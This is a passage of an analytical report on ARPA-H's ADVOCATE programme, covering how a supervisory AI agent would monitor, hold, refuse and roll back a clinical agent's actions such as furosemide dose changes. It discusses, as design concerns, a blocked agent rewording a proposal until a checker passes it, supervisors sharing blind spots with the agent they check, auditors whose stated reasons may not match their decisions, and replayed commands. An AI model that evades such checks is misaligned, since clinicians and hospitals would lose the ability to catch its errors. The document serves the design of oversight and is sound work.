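The lung nodule case also shows that a blocked agent may try again. If a checker has a 5 per cent chance of missing a bad action, and the agent rewords the same proposal twice, the chance that at least one of the three versions gets through is about 14 per cent, assuming the checker judges each one independently. A supervisor should therefore link repeated attempts to the original proposal and become stricter after a refusal.

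Some checkers only comment on the agent's output and do not change it. *DIASENTINEL* (2026) describes a system that writes reports on patients' risk of diabetes and checks each one before a clinician sees it. Four fixed checks compare the report with the calculated risk, the values in the patient's record, the trends over time and the cited guidelines. A language model then checks whether the guideline passages support the recommendations. Each check returns "pass", "flag" or "skipped", and the clinician sees the results beside the unaltered report.

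This works because a clinician reads the report before anything happens to the patient. If an agent changes doses by itself, the change may take effect before anyone reads the comment. The "skipped" label is still worth copying in any protocol, because without it a receiver could mistake an unchecked action for one that passed.

### Reviewing finished cases and watching for drift

Sample review can be partly automatic. *READY or Not* (2026) uses clinical audit as its running example. An AI agent receives a question about a patient's past care, searches the record and gives a verdict. The hospital accepts the verdict if the agent's reported confidence meets a threshold, and otherwise sends it to a person. Because this happens after the agent has finished, changing the threshold doesn't change what the agent did, so the hospital can test many thresholds on stored cases and count the errors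 each would have let through.

That shortcut does not work for checks that block actions. The radiology agent changed its behaviour after each refusal, so hospitals cannot tell from a stored record what the agent would have done under a stricter or looser checker. They would have to test blocking thresholds in simulation or in live use.

Reviewers also need large samples to detect a change in an agent's error rate. If 3 per cent of its decisions contain a serious error, a random sample of 200 will include about six. If an update raised the rate to 5 per cent, reviewers would need to read about 1,500 decisions from before the update and 1,500 from after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change at the usual level of statistical significance. They could find more errors per hour by picking large dose changes or low-confidence cases, but a sample chosen that way overstates the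 agent's overall error rate.

This review becomes more important when clinicians no longer routinely approve the agent's outputs. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* distinguishes "human-in-the-loop" systems, in which staff review the AI's outputs and decide how to use them, from "human-on-the-loop" systems, in which the AI acts first and staff oversee it afterwards. ADVOCATE aims to move from in-the-loop to on-the-loop. When clinicians approve each output, their edits and overrides give the hospital a running count of the agent's mistakes at no extra cost. Once the agent acts alone, the hospital loses most of that count and has to pay reviewers to replace it.

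Kaiser's planned shadow-mode deployments resemble what the same paper calls silent deployment. They would let the supervisory agent judge real proposals before any patient depends on it. The method is limited for treatment decisions, because if the agent proposes 80 mg and the clinician keeps the patient on 40 mg, nobody finds out how the patient would have done on 80 mg.

Aggregate figures vary too much in ordinary use for every dip to signal a lasting decline. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a COVID-19 diagnostic tool that hospitals followed for 19 weeks. Its score for telling sick patients from healthy ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, averaged about 0.70 but varied between 0.66 and 0.74 in different parts of the period. A supervisor that raised an alarm at every dip of 0.03 would have raised alarms when there was no lasting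 decline.

Averages can also hide a failure in one function. The same review describes a voice-based monitoring system that completed 94 per cent of its questions about daily activities but fewer than 10 per cent of those about treatment. A clinical agent's figures should therefore be available separately for each function, such as dose changes, triage and appointments.

### Stanford's supervisory agent

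Warraich, ADVOCATE's manager, told Fierce Healthcare that the supervisory agent would be the harder of the two to develop. ARPA-H describes Stanford's three stages in one sentence of its award announcement, as a "compute-escalating" pipeline. The Stanford team does not appear to have published a paper on the pipeline, so the details below are inferences from the names of the stages.

The outlier filter presumably compares each output with what is usual for similar patients. An order for 800 mg of furosemide would stand out, as would a higher dose for a patient whose weight had fallen. This comparison takes little enough computation to run on every output. However, it will tend to flag correct treatment of rare conditions, and it will pass common mistakes. If an update made the agent routinely double doses, a filter that kept learning from recent data would soon treat the doubled doses as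 normal.

Rule-based screening would catch violations that someone has anticipated. One rule might hold any diuretic increase if the last potassium result is more than 14 days old. This rule would stop the order for 80 mg, even though the dose is ordinary.

The last stage is a "deep-research auditing agent". "Deep research" usually means that a language model searches many sources before it writes an answer. Such an agent could split the furosemide proposal into separate claims: that the patient gained 2 kg in three days, that the gain is fluid, that the potassium level is safe and that 80 mg is the right next dose. It could then check each claim against the record or a guideline. A clinician would see which claim had failed without rereading the whole case. The auditor's stated reasons may also not reflect its decision, so the clinician should check the evidence it cites.

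The term "compute-escalating" suggests that only some outputs reach this compute-intensive stage. Which outputs reach it matters a great deal, because the auditor cannot catch errors in outputs it never receives.

### ADVOCATE's targets for the supervisor

In the January solicitation, ARPA-H set targets for each half of Phase 1:

| What ARPA-H measures | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether the clinical agent is accurate | >85% | >95% |
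| Recognising good treatment advice | >85% | >95% |
| Measuring how often the agent makes things up (its hallucination rate) | >85% | >95% |
| Judging how uncertain the agent's clinical conclusions are | >85% | >95% |
| Judging how urgent a case is and how risky it would be to intervene | >90% | >97% |
| Judging whether tasks go to the right member of the care team | >90% | >97% |
| Response time | <3 s | <1 s |
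| Quality of summaries for the clinical team (0–100) | >80 | >95 |
| Clinicians' acceptance of the app (0–100) | >80 | >90 |

ARPA-H has since amended the solicitation. Apadula's summary in *ARPA-H's ADVOCATE Program* reports a narrower focus on heart failure and mentions no new figures for the supervisor. It also reports that a high degree of automation became a primary consideration in judging bids for both agents, which may favour supervisors that refer few cases to clinicians.

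The main problem with the percentages is that ARPA-H does not define them. The original table lists the accuracy target twice, with the same figures, but neither entry explains what counts as a correct judgement. If accuracy means the share of outputs that the supervisor classifies correctly, a supervisor that approves everything could pass. The clinical agent's serious error rate must be below 5 per cent in the first year and below 3 per cent in the second. If an agent just meets those limits, approving all its outputs would be correct at least 95 per cent of the time in the first year and at least 97 per cent in the second. The supervisor's accuracy targets for those years are 85 and 95 per cent.

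Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately would prevent this. Sensitivity is the share of erroneous outputs that the supervisor flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that it leaves alone. A supervisor that approves everything has a specificity of 100 per cent and a sensitivity of zero. "Recognition of high-quality treatment recommendations" might be intended as something like specificity, but the table has no clear measure of sensitivity.

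The unit of measurement is also unspecified. One telephone call might contain 40 statements, three proposed actions and one overall plan, and a supervisor could score very differently on each. The hallucination target is even harder to interpret, because a rate describes many outputs together. It could require the supervisor to estimate the rate to within a certain distance of the true value, or to recognise individual false statements. ARPA-H also expects the supervisor to monitor drift but sets no target for how quickly it should detect it.

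Someone also has to decide what the right answers were. ARPA-H plans to use clinicians' judgements and manual review in the second year. Clinicians often disagree about a diuretic dose, so the evaluator would need several clinicians per case and a rule for settling disagreements. Even answers that look definite can need rechecking. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes AI auditors that rechecked the answers in a test of medical calculations under physician oversight. The auditors looked up the scoring rule, checked that the case contained the necessary facts, compared the extracted values with the text and redid the calculation.

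The test set also has to be large enough. If 3 per cent of outputs contain a serious error, a thousand outputs will include only about 30. A supervisor that caught 29 of them would score 97 per cent, but its true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 83 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that sensitivity is above 95 per cent, the evaluator would need to see the supervisor catch 59 errors out of 59, which would take about 2,000 outputs at that error rate. The evaluator could save time by planting errors in synthetic cases, although these may be easier to spot than the agent's own errors.

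### Alerts and missed errors in 1,000 outputs

Even a supervisor that met the targets under a strict definition would raise more false alerts than real ones. Suppose the clinical agent produces 1,000 outputs, 30 of which contain a serious error, and the supervisor has a sensitivity and a specificity of 95 per cent. This assumes that ARPA-H's accuracy target applies to both measures. On average, the supervisor flags 28.5 of the 30 errors and misses one or two. It also flags 5 per cent of the 970 acceptable outputs, or 48.5, so only 37 per cent of its 77 alerts are real.

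In general, the share of alerts that are real is ps ÷ [ps + (1 − p)(1 − c)], where p is the error rate, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. The table shows this share under other assumptions, starting with the first-year targets.

| Error rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alerts per 1,000 | Share real | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 85% | 85% | 185 | 23% | 7.5 |
| 3% | 95% | 95% | 77 | 37% | 1.5 |
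| 3% | 99% | 95% | 78 | 38% | 0.3 |
| 3% | 95% | 99% | 38 | 75% | 1.5 |
| 0.5% | 95% | 95% | 55 | 9% | 0.3 |

Specificity affects the quality of alerts much more than sensitivity does, because acceptable outputs outnumber errors by about 32 to 1. Raising specificity from 95 to 99 per cent halves the number of alerts and doubles the share that flag real errors. Raising sensitivity by the same amount barely changes either figure, but it prevents most of the remaining missed errors. A manufacturer has no reason to prefer one improvement over the other if accuracy is reported as a single figure.

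In the last row, the clinical agent's error rate falls from 3 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Patients are safer, but only one alert in 11 now points to a real error. Clinicians who have dismissed ten false alerts in a row are likely to look less carefully at the next one, and each alert takes up staff time. A hospital would therefore need to reset the supervisor's threshold as the agent improves.

*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* reports that two in every three blocks were unnecessary, which is close to the calculation's result that 63 per cent of alerts were false. The match is partly luck, because the study deliberately included misleading documents and its error rates may not resemble those of an agent in ordinary use.

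*Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on the effect of rare errors. It introduces the Ensemble Monitoring Model, which monitors an AI tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans. Five other models read the same scan, and the radiologist sees the share that agree with the tool as a confidence score. In a test on nearly 3,000 scans, low-confidence warnings improved accuracy when the tool reported a bleed, however common bleeds were. But when the tool reported no bleed and bleeds were rare, false alarms often outweighed the gains, because the tool was already right nearly every time.

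Stanford's pipeline for ADVOCATE could reduce false alerts by alerting clinicians only when an output fails two rounds of checks. Suppose two screening stages forward 24 of the 30 serious errors and 97 of the 970 acceptable outputs to an auditor with 95 per cent sensitivity and specificity. Clinicians would receive about 28 alerts, 82 per cent of them real. However, the system would miss about seven serious errors, six of them at the screening stages, instead of the one or two it would miss if the auditor examined every output. Sending the auditor a random sample of the outputs that passed screening would at least show roughly how many errors those stages miss.

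### How long a judgement can take

The supervisor's response time runs from query to answer, so it includes the time spent passing messages as well as judging. If a message takes the full 100 milliseconds each way, a supervisor with a one-second limit has 800 milliseconds left to judge. That is plenty of time to apply rules and perhaps enough to run a small language model.

The clinical agent has the same time limits for its own replies, three seconds in the first year and one second in the second. If the supervisor checks each spoken sentence after the agent composes it, the patient could wait six seconds for an answer in the first year and two in the second. Two seconds is noticeable on the telephone but tolerable. The supervisor could save time by following the conversation as it happens, so that it only has to judge the newest sentence.

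Most actions can wait longer than a telephone reply:

| Action | Typical time available for a judgement |
|---|---|
| Telling a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance | None; check it afterwards |
| Giving treatment advice in a live call | About a second, or longer if the agent offers to call back |
| Telling a patient to skip tonight's tablet | Until the tablet is due |
| Raising a dose from tomorrow | Minutes to hours |
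| Booking a routine blood test or appointment | Hours |

Advice to call an ambulance should go straight through because a needless trip to hospital is usually less harmful than a delayed one. For the other actions, the deadline depends on the patient more than on the type of order. Lowering a dose can be more urgent than raising one, for example if the patient is dizzy and due to take another tablet in an hour.

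When the supervisor pauses an action, it also has to pause any related ones. If it stops the furosemide order but the message about the new dose still goes out, the patient can act on the message by taking two of the 40 mg tablets they already have at home. The supervisor can safely take its time judging the order only if the message is paused too.

### Errors that both systems share

The figures so far assume that the supervisor catches this agent's errors as well as it catches errors in general. That may be untrue if both systems use the same language model, were trained on the same data or make mistakes about the same kind of patient. Suppose that some of the 30 serious errors come from such a shared weakness, and that the supervisor approves all of those but still catches 95 per cent of the rest.

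| Errors from a shared blind spot | Caught | Missed | Alerts | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 | 1.5 | 77 | 37% |
| One in ten | 26 | 4 | 74 | 35% |
| One in three | 19 | 11 | 68 | 28% |
| Half | 14 | 16 | 63 | 23% |

If a third of the errors are shared, the supervisor misses seven times as many as it would if its misses were independent of the agent's errors. Yet the number of alerts falls only from 77 to 68, which a busy team would hardly notice. Hospitals can detect the problem only by reviewing outputs that the supervisor approved, though many would be tempted to review only the alerts. In a random sample of 300 approvals, reviewers would expect to find three or four serious errors if a third are shared, and probably one or none if the misses are independent.

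ARPA-H calls it "essential" to develop and train the supervisor separately from the clinical agent, partly so that the supervisor is not too ready to agree with it. According to the *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions*, ARPA-H also required bidders for both agents to submit technically independent proposals. Different organisations won the two kinds of award.

Separate teams can still build similar systems. The technical requirements allow both agents to run on the same foundation model. Both will also learn from the same health systems' records and from feedback by clinicians there. If those clinicians usually prescribe too little of a heart failure drug, both agents may learn that the low dose is normal. ARPA-H also wants the two kinds of team to work closely together as they develop their products, which makes the connection between the products work better but gives each team more chances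 to adapt to the other's mistakes.

A supervisor would miss some errors even if its model had nothing in common with the clinical agent's. If the patient's husband stepped on the scale by mistake, both agents would see the same 2 kg gain. A supervisor that relies entirely on the clinical agent's event stream inherits any errors in it. It would be more independent if it could fetch laboratory results and the medication list itself, and if it worked out its own answer before reading the agent's reasoning. Neither step would correct the weight, so a large dose change might also need a second weighing.

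Repeating a check with the same model helps less than it appears to, because it reduces only random errors. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* used five independent runs of one model to examine each case and put the results to a vote to reduce random variation. If a model is wrong 15 per cent of the time and its errors are independent between runs, a majority of five is wrong less than 3 per cent of the time. If the model misunderstands the same cases in every run, the majority is still wrong 15 per cent of the time.

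Partly for this reason, Fang and colleagues used five models with different architectures. They found that monitoring improved as they added models, with four or five working best. But most of their monitor's failures were on scans that human radiologists also find hard, such as those with very faint bleeds. Some overlap in errors therefore comes from the difficulty of the case, and varying the models will not remove it. Agreement can also be misleading when AI agents work through a case together. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) classifies the ways such collaborations fail.

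For ADVOCATE, the evaluator could measure the overlap by testing both agents on the same cases, for which clinicians have settled the answers, and counting how often both are wrong. If the clinical agent is wrong in 3 per cent of cases and the supervisor's judgement is wrong in 5 per cent, independent errors would coincide in about 1.5 cases per 1,000. A much higher rate would point to a shared weakness. The evaluator would have to repeat the test whenever either agent's underlying model changed.

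### What hospitals do now

Hospitals would have little existing monitoring to build on. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample of US hospitals in which 58.1 per cent monitored their AI tools after introducing them in 2024. Most of those had no continuous way to detect drift, and 47.4 per cent of hospitals did not evaluate accuracy after deployment. Radiology, which accounts for about 76 per cent of the AI devices the FDA has authorised, still relies mostly on staff who manually review a small number of past cases, according to Fang and colleagues.

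The Ensemble Monitoring Model is a clear advance on this because it scores each scan as the radiologist reads it and needs no access to the inner workings of the commercial product. However, it would be hard to extend to a clinical agent. It needs labelled examples for each use, whereas ARPA-H wants one supervisor that works for any disease. Labelling would also be harder, because several furosemide doses may be acceptable for the same patient, while a scan either shows a bleed or does not. The monitor's performance also differed by patients' gender, age and race, so a hospital would have to check a supervisory agent separately for each group.

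Hospitals have few established monitoring methods to adopt. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, describe the evidence on specific methods as sparse and heterogeneous. There is also little guidance on who should do the monitoring. Evans (2026) reviewed 32 publications that advise on developing and evaluating decision support software that learns from data. Nine made no recommendation about involving health professionals. The other 23 recommended involving them in most stages of a product's life, but none suggested involving them in monitoring after launch. ADVOCATE depends on clinicians after launch to settle disputed cases and to find errors that the supervisory agent has approved.

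## Control: which commands the interface would carry, and who may give them

A supervisor that finds a problem can correct it only if the clinical agent or the systems around it accept outside commands. ARPA-H leaves these commands to the teams, so a protocol would have to name each one and define its effect. If "pause" stopped one order in one product and the whole agent in another, staff could cause harm by using it in an emergency.

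### Commands short of a full stop

The table runs roughly from the mildest command to the strongest. "Fleet" means all the sites that run the same agent.

| Command | Effect | Scope | Duration | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain | The agent answers a question about a decision and carries on | One decision | Until it answers | Nothing to reverse |
| Hold | A proposed action waits | One action and anything that depends on it | Minutes to hours, with a fixed end | Release it |
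| Refuse | The action cannot take effect | One proposal and its rewordings | Permanent | A clinician orders the treatment, or the agent proposes it again on new data |
| Require approval | A clinician must sign every action of a given class | A patient or a site | Until a review date | Lift the requirement |
| Lower a limit | The agent may act only within a narrower range | A patient, a site or the fleet | Until a review date | Restore the earlier value |
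| Withdraw a tool | The agent loses access to, say, prescribing | A site or the fleet | Until someone fixes the cause | Issue new credentials after a check |
| Return to an earlier version | An older model, prompt or rule set takes over | A site or the fleet | Until a corrected version is ready | Install the corrected version |
| Hand over the conversation | A person speaks or writes in the agent's place | One conversation | Until the person hands it back | Return it with a note of what was agreed |

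Asking for an explanation does not delay anything. To make the 80 mg order wait for the answer, the supervisory agent must also send a hold.

A hold needs a rule for what happens when it runs out. If the action then goes ahead, a missed message counts as consent. For a dose increase, it is safer to treat no reply as a refusal, because the patient stays on a dose that a clinician has already accepted. But if the held action is telling a dizzy patient to skip tonight's tablet, a refusal means the patient takes it. The sender should therefore state in each hold what happens when it expires.

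Requiring approval moves work to clinicians. If an agent manages 2,000 patients and raises diuretic doses for 19 per cent of them in a month, requiring a signature for every increase would produce 380 requests, or about 13 a day.

The protocol should carry separate limits for dose increases and decreases. If UpDoc's default limit of 20 per cent per change applied to furosemide, an agent could not halve the dose of a patient who had become badly dehydrated. The protocol should also specify whether a new limit applies to existing prescriptions, since a patient who has been stable on 80 mg for a year should not drop to 40 mg because the hospital tightened its rule for new orders.

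An agent can still give advice about doses after a hospital withdraws its prescribing tool, so the hospital also has to forbid that advice.

Rolling back to an earlier version affects only future decisions. If the faulty version doubled some patients' doses, those patients stay on the doubled doses until someone reviews them. Rollback also requires the model's supplier to still offer the old model. Amigo's *Runtime Safety*, the documentation for a commercial platform for healthcare agents, says that staff start a rollback deliberately and that failed simulations or signs of drift do not trigger one automatically.

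Staff using Amigo's platform can also listen to a live call, send the agent guidance, take over and hand the call back. While a person is in charge, the agent's background work on the same problem should stop too. Otherwise the agent might send the order for 80 mg while a nurse is telling the patient to stay on 40 mg.

### What makes a remote command dependable

Suppose the hospital's safety team sends an agent a new rule that any furosemide order above 40 mg a day needs a signature. The agent runs in the manufacturer's data centre, and the team cannot see whether the rule has arrived.

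The agent first has to establish who sent the command. A digital signature, a code computed from the message with a secret key, shows that the holder of the key sent the message and that nobody altered it on the way. The agent then has to check separately whether this sender may give this command for this patient or site.

Next, the agent acknowledges the command, which confirms only that it arrived. The team also needs confirmation that the rule is in force, preferably from a system other than the agent. For example, the hospital's record system could report that it rejected a test order for 80 mg. A command that arrives can still fail to take effect. According to Amigo's documentation, its platform's standard route for sending data to outside systems tries each delivery at most once and does not check later whether it succeeded, so a brief fault can become a permanent failure that the customer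 has to find.

Each command also needs an expiry time, after which the agent ignores it. If a connection failure delays a "release" command by four hours, new blood results may have arrived, and the order it releases may no longer be safe.

An attacker who cannot forge a signature can still record a genuine command and send it again, which is called a replay. If the hospital once allowed 80 mg without sign-off and later withdrew that permission, the old command still carries a valid signature. Replays can be prevented by giving every command a unique number and having the agent refuse any command whose number it has already acted on.

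Legitimate senders also repeat commands when they get no reply. If a command number repeats, the agent should return the original result without running the command again. Commands should also state the final value. "Set the limit to 40 mg" does no harm if it arrives twice under different numbers, but "lower the limit by 40 mg" arriving twice would take an 80 mg limit to zero. Amigo's voice agents reject an identical request only while the first is still running, so a repeat a minute later can go through.

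Finally, two genuine commands can arrive in the wrong order or come from people who don't know about each other. If each command names the version of the settings it is meant to replace, the agent can reject any command based on outdated settings and tell the sender what has changed.

### One hold command in the furosemide case

In the event record, the supervisory agent allowed the 80 mg order at 07:09:39 and the clinical agent sent it a second later. If the supervisory agent had sent a hold instead, the order and the message to the patient would both have waited.

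The case is harder if the reason for the hold appears later. Suppose a creatinine result arrives from another clinic at 07:30 and is well above the earlier result. It might mean that a higher dose would injure the kidneys.

| Time | Sender | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 07:30:00 | Supervisory agent | Hold H7 on the furosemide order in P1. Leave the blood test in place. If the order has gone, request cancellation. |
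| 07:30:00 | Clinical agent | H7 received |
| 07:30:01 | Clinical agent | Too late to hold: order 5521 sent at 07:09:40, patient told at 07:10:02. Cancellation requested. |
| 07:30:02 | Record system | Order 5521: cancellation pending |
| 07:30:05 | Clinical agent | To the patient: take one 40 mg tablet today, not two. Please reply. |
| 07:31:10 | Pharmacy | Order 5521 cancelled, nothing dispensed |
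| 07:31:12 | Record system | Order 5521 cancelled; previous order for 40 mg active again |
| 07:44:20 | Patient | Has taken one tablet |
| 07:44:21 | Clinical agent | H7 completed by cancellation; case sent to a clinician |

The hold applies only to the furosemide order because a hold on the whole proposal would also have stopped the blood test, which the patient now needs more than before. The record system has to restore the 40 mg prescription, or the patient would have no valid prescription for furosemide. The protocol also has to allow "too late" as a response. If it allowed only "accepted" or "rejected", the supervisory agent might record a successful hold on an order that was already at the pharmacy.

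Pharmacies in the United States can already receive such cancellations electronically. Surescripts runs a network that carries prescriptions between clinics and pharmacies. Its *CancelRx and CancelRx Response* describes a message instructing a pharmacy to inactivate a prescription and dispense nothing more, and the pharmacy's separate reply. In the software described in Health Samurai's *CancelRx Message*, the order's status changes to "cancelled" only after the pharmacy confirms, which is the behaviour the agent's protocol needs.

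The replies in a British system are more informative. Vision Health's *Cancellation Response Message* lists one reply for when a pharmacy has downloaded a prescription but not dispensed it, in which case staff should call the pharmacy, and another for when the patient has already collected it, in which case they should call the patient. If a cancellation arrives before the prescription, the central system stores the cancellation and applies it when the prescription arrives. An agent should treat an early hold in the same way.

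Cancelling a prescription usually works, but not reliably enough to take for granted. *Impact of CancelRx on discontinuation of controlled substance prescriptions* cites two studies with success rates of 92.4 and 93 per cent, and notes that only some pharmacies' software can halt a prescription already in process. *CancelRx implementation* reports on 48 cancellations observed in the first three months at one health system. Automatic matching to a prescription failed for four of them, and pharmacists had to match those by hand. One reason was that the prescription had moved to another pharmacy.

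The older methods, such as telephone calls and faxes, seem worse. According to Healio's *CancelRx linked to immediate persistent reduction in medication dispensing* (2023), pharmacies dispense 1.5 to 5 per cent of medicines after prescribers discontinue them in the record, and about a third of these cases carry a high risk of harm. The proportion fell at once when a health system introduced electronic cancellation, and stayed lower.

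The patient already had 40 mg tablets at home and an instruction to take two, and none of these messages can take the tablets back. The reply at 07:44 therefore matters more than the pharmacy's.

### A gate before the action, or intervention afterwards

A gate is a checkpoint that an action must pass before it takes effect. The alternative is to let the agent act and have the supervisor reverse what it finds wrong. A gate that breaks down blocks every action, whereas if the supervisor in the second design breaks down, all the agent's actions stand, including those it would have reversed.

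Gates also let fewer errors through. In the earlier example, 1,000 outputs contain 30 serious errors and the supervisor catches 28.5. With a gate, only the 1.5 that the supervisor misses take effect. Now suppose there is no gate, all 30 errors are prescriptions already at the pharmacy, and 92.4 per cent of cancellations succeed. About two of the caught errors then stay in force as well, for a total of nearly four. False alarms are also more disruptive without a gate. A gate delays 48 or 49 good orders, while later intervention cancels them after the patient has heard about the new dose.

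A gate causes delay, so it does not suit every action. Hospitals have traditionally set permissions by how sensitive the data are. Hughes (2026), in *Healthcare AI Governance*, argues that an agent's permissions should depend on what it could break: whether an action is reversible, whether it changes a live record system and how far its effects spread before a person sees them. By that test, prescriptions need a gate, but an appointment can go through and be corrected later.

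A hospital could also queue each order for ten minutes and send it unless the supervisor objects. Because no reply would count as approval, a lost connection would let every order through. The queue is safe only if the supervisor must also approve each order before it is sent.

Current products apply approval gates unevenly. On Amigo's platform, a hospital can require a person to approve an agent's requests to other systems. The setting is off by default and works in text conversations but not on the telephone. The platform also checks the agent's spoken replies against its rules, but it records the result without interrupting the call. A hospital that bought "human approval" for its agent would need to ask which channels and tools the approval covers.

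### Three designs for a gate

UpDoc's entry in ADVOCATE builds the check on orders into the product, in the clinician-built rules that ARPA-H describes. The language model can propose an 80 mg dose but is not authorized to order it.

The closest evidence comes from UpDoc's insulin product, which the FDA cleared without clinical testing. *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (Shrestha, 2026) traces the product to a randomised trial at Stanford in 2021 and 2022, in which a voice assistant helped patients adjust their insulin. That trial assessed an earlier system as a whole, so it provides little evidence of how well a rules layer stops bad actions. UpDoc does not appear to have published tests of the heart failure version.

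Shrestha also identifies the main weakness of this design. A fixed dosing rule will not invent a dose, but it will calculate the wrong one if the language model passes it the wrong facts. If a patient reports a glucose of 113 and the software records 130, the rule will run correctly but use the wrong number. Confirming important values with the patient helps more than adding rules.

Xu, Bao and colleagues propose an architecture, the Clinical Harness, that keeps the checks on an agent's actions separate from the agent. Each thing the agent can do is a registered "skill" with a card that lists its intended patients, inputs, units, evidence, known failures and fallback. When the agent proposes a step, the harness checks whether the skill is registered, whether the input is valid and whether a clinician must confirm. An unregistered input stops the process. A skill can be restricted or suspended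 if clinicians repeatedly override it or its performance drops. Nobody has yet tested the harness as a whole. The plan is to validate each skill next, then run the harness silently beside normal care.

*ClinGuard* goes furthest towards a working gate. Its supervisory layer runs inside the hospital's own network and puts each proposal through five checks in order:

1. whether the agent has permission and is using only the data it needs;
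2. whether every claim has a source;
3. whether the hospital's policies allow the step;
4. whether the proposal is complete and consistent;
5. how risky it is, and who must sign.

If a check fails, the layer skips the remaining checks and either sends the proposal back for revision or blocks it and refers it to a person. If all five checks pass, the layer signs an authorisation that covers a hash of the exact action. An order for 80 mg could not go out under an approval for 40 mg, because the hash would not match. The agent has no credentials for the record system, so it cannot bypass the layer.

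The developers tested the layer on a workstation with stored and synthetic records. The task was discharging patients to nursing facilities. They inserted five kinds of fault into proposals, such as outdated data, an invented policy number or a half-finished task reported as complete. They counted a fault as caught only if the check flagged the faulty version but not the original. The layer caught 91.1 per cent of 1,000 faults in synthetic records and 87.4 per cent of 500 in records derived from real patients. The checks and record-keeping took a median of about 80 to 110 milliseconds, while the language model took around 25 seconds.

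These results show that the mechanism responds as designed. They are weak evidence about natural errors because the developers derived the faults from the gate's own rules. No proposal in the tests reached approval, partly because the records lacked required forms, so the tests do not show that the gate lets good actions through. The link for writing orders into a commercial record system does not exist yet. *ClinGuard* notes that record vendors generally offer standard ways to read data but restrict write access and negotiate it by contract.

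The design is also more cautious than ADVOCATE. It lets the agent act alone only on low-risk administrative tasks and keeps high-risk clinical orders as drafts until a clinician signs them. The furosemide order would therefore wait for a signature, the routine approval that ARPA-H wants to end.

### Who may give which command

ARPA-H describes the clinical agent as under the control of the health system, and asks health systems to require clinician approval in high-risk situations. By the end of Phase 1, they must have automated control of the agent in place, based on "organizational objectives and inputs from Supervisory agent". This suggests that the hospital's policy decides what happens and that the supervisory agent supplies one of the inputs. The solicitation does not divide authority any further. A workable division might look like this:

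| Party | May see | May hold or refuse | May change | May restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Their own record | Anything in their own care | Their preferences, or whether to use the agent at all | The agent for themselves, with their clinician's agreement |
| Treating clinician | Their own patients' records | Any action for those patients | Treatment plans and limits for those patients, within the site's limits | Whatever they paused for those patients |
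| Supervisory agent | The data it needs to judge each action | Any proposed action at its site | Limits, but only to tighten them and only for a fixed time | Only actions it held itself |
| Health system's safety team | Coded records across the site, identified ones for an investigation | Any class of action at the site | Limits, tools and approval rules, within the manufacturer's tested range | Functions it limited itself |
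| Manufacturer | Technical data and coded records | A function or version across the fleet | Models, prompts, rules and the tested range | Corrected versions, once each site accepts them |
| Regulator | Totals, and individual cases on request | Nothing directly; it acts through the manufacturer | Nothing directly | Nothing directly, but it can set conditions |

The table makes it easier to add restrictions than to lift them, because a mistaken restriction usually leaves time to correct it. A supervisory agent can impose a signature requirement within a second, but only a person responsible for a site can lift that site's rule. Restrictions can still cause harm, since a patient with 2 kg of extra fluid may need the higher dose today. Every restriction should therefore have an end date, and a named person should be told about it at once.

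Commercial products may divide authority more coarsely. On Amigo's platform, operators, administrators and owners all hold the single permission that covers intervention in live conversations. That may be adequate for a call centre, but a hospital would want a nurse to be able to take over a call without being able to change the dose limit for the whole site.

### When commands conflict

Suppose the supervisory agent holds the furosemide order because the potassium result is 19 days old. The patient's cardiologist has a normal result from yesterday, on paper from another clinic, and releases the hold. The cardiologist's decision should stand, because the cardiologist is responsible for the patient and has information the software lacks. The release should be recorded with the cardiologist's name and reason, and the supervisory agent should keep checking for the new blood test.

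Suppose the cardiologist tells the agent to order 160 mg, which is above the site's limit. The supervisory agent should block the order. The cardiologist can still prescribe 160 mg personally in the record system, as they could before the hospital had an agent, because the limit applies only to orders the agent places.

Clinicians may also release holds out of habit, particularly if most alerts are false. *ClinGuard* proposes a limit on the override rate. When clinicians exceed the limit, the hospital tries a new threshold in shadow mode and applies it only after clinicians have reviewed the results.

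If the manufacturer allows dose increases of up to 40 mg at a time and the hospital allows only 20 mg, the lower limit should apply. Choosing the stricter rule does not work when one rule requires an action that the other forbids. For example, the manufacturer may require an immediate dose reduction when potassium falls below a certain level, while the hospital forbids any dose change without a signature. Xu, Bao and colleagues would send conflicting outputs to reconciliation or review instead of averaging them. For a dangerous potassium level, the protocol would also need a deadline for that review and a default if nobody answers.

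If a hospital finds that four patients' doses doubled after last night's update, it should be able to restrict the agent locally without waiting for the manufacturer. It should not be able to restrict the agent at other hospitals, because the cause might be its own record system sending weights in pounds instead of kilograms. The local restriction should alert the manufacturer, which can compare sites and decide what to do at all of them.

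A command sent to the whole fleet may not suit every site. A maximum dose of 40 mg might work at most sites, but many patients at a specialist heart failure clinic need more and would have to wait for signatures. The clinic should comply with the limit first, then request an exception. When the manufacturer loosens a limit, it should start with a few sites, since a mistake would otherwise reach every patient on the same day.

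### Changing the settings of an authorised device

The main argument for giving outsiders live control is that they could act sooner than the manufacturer. The furosemide agent reads weights every morning, so if a hospital finds a fault on Monday and the manufacturer needs until Friday to correct it, the agent will process four more mornings of readings in the meantime. The manufacturer also has a commercial interest in keeping its product running, which a hospital or an independent supervisory agent does not share.

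The main objection is that the FDA authorises a product based on how it behaved in tests, and different settings may change that behaviour. The FDA's clearance letter to UpDoc requires a new submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless an approved plan covers it. A company that fails to make a required submission is marketing a device that is legally "adulterated" and "misbranded". The letter does not address changes that a hospital or another company's software makes from outside.

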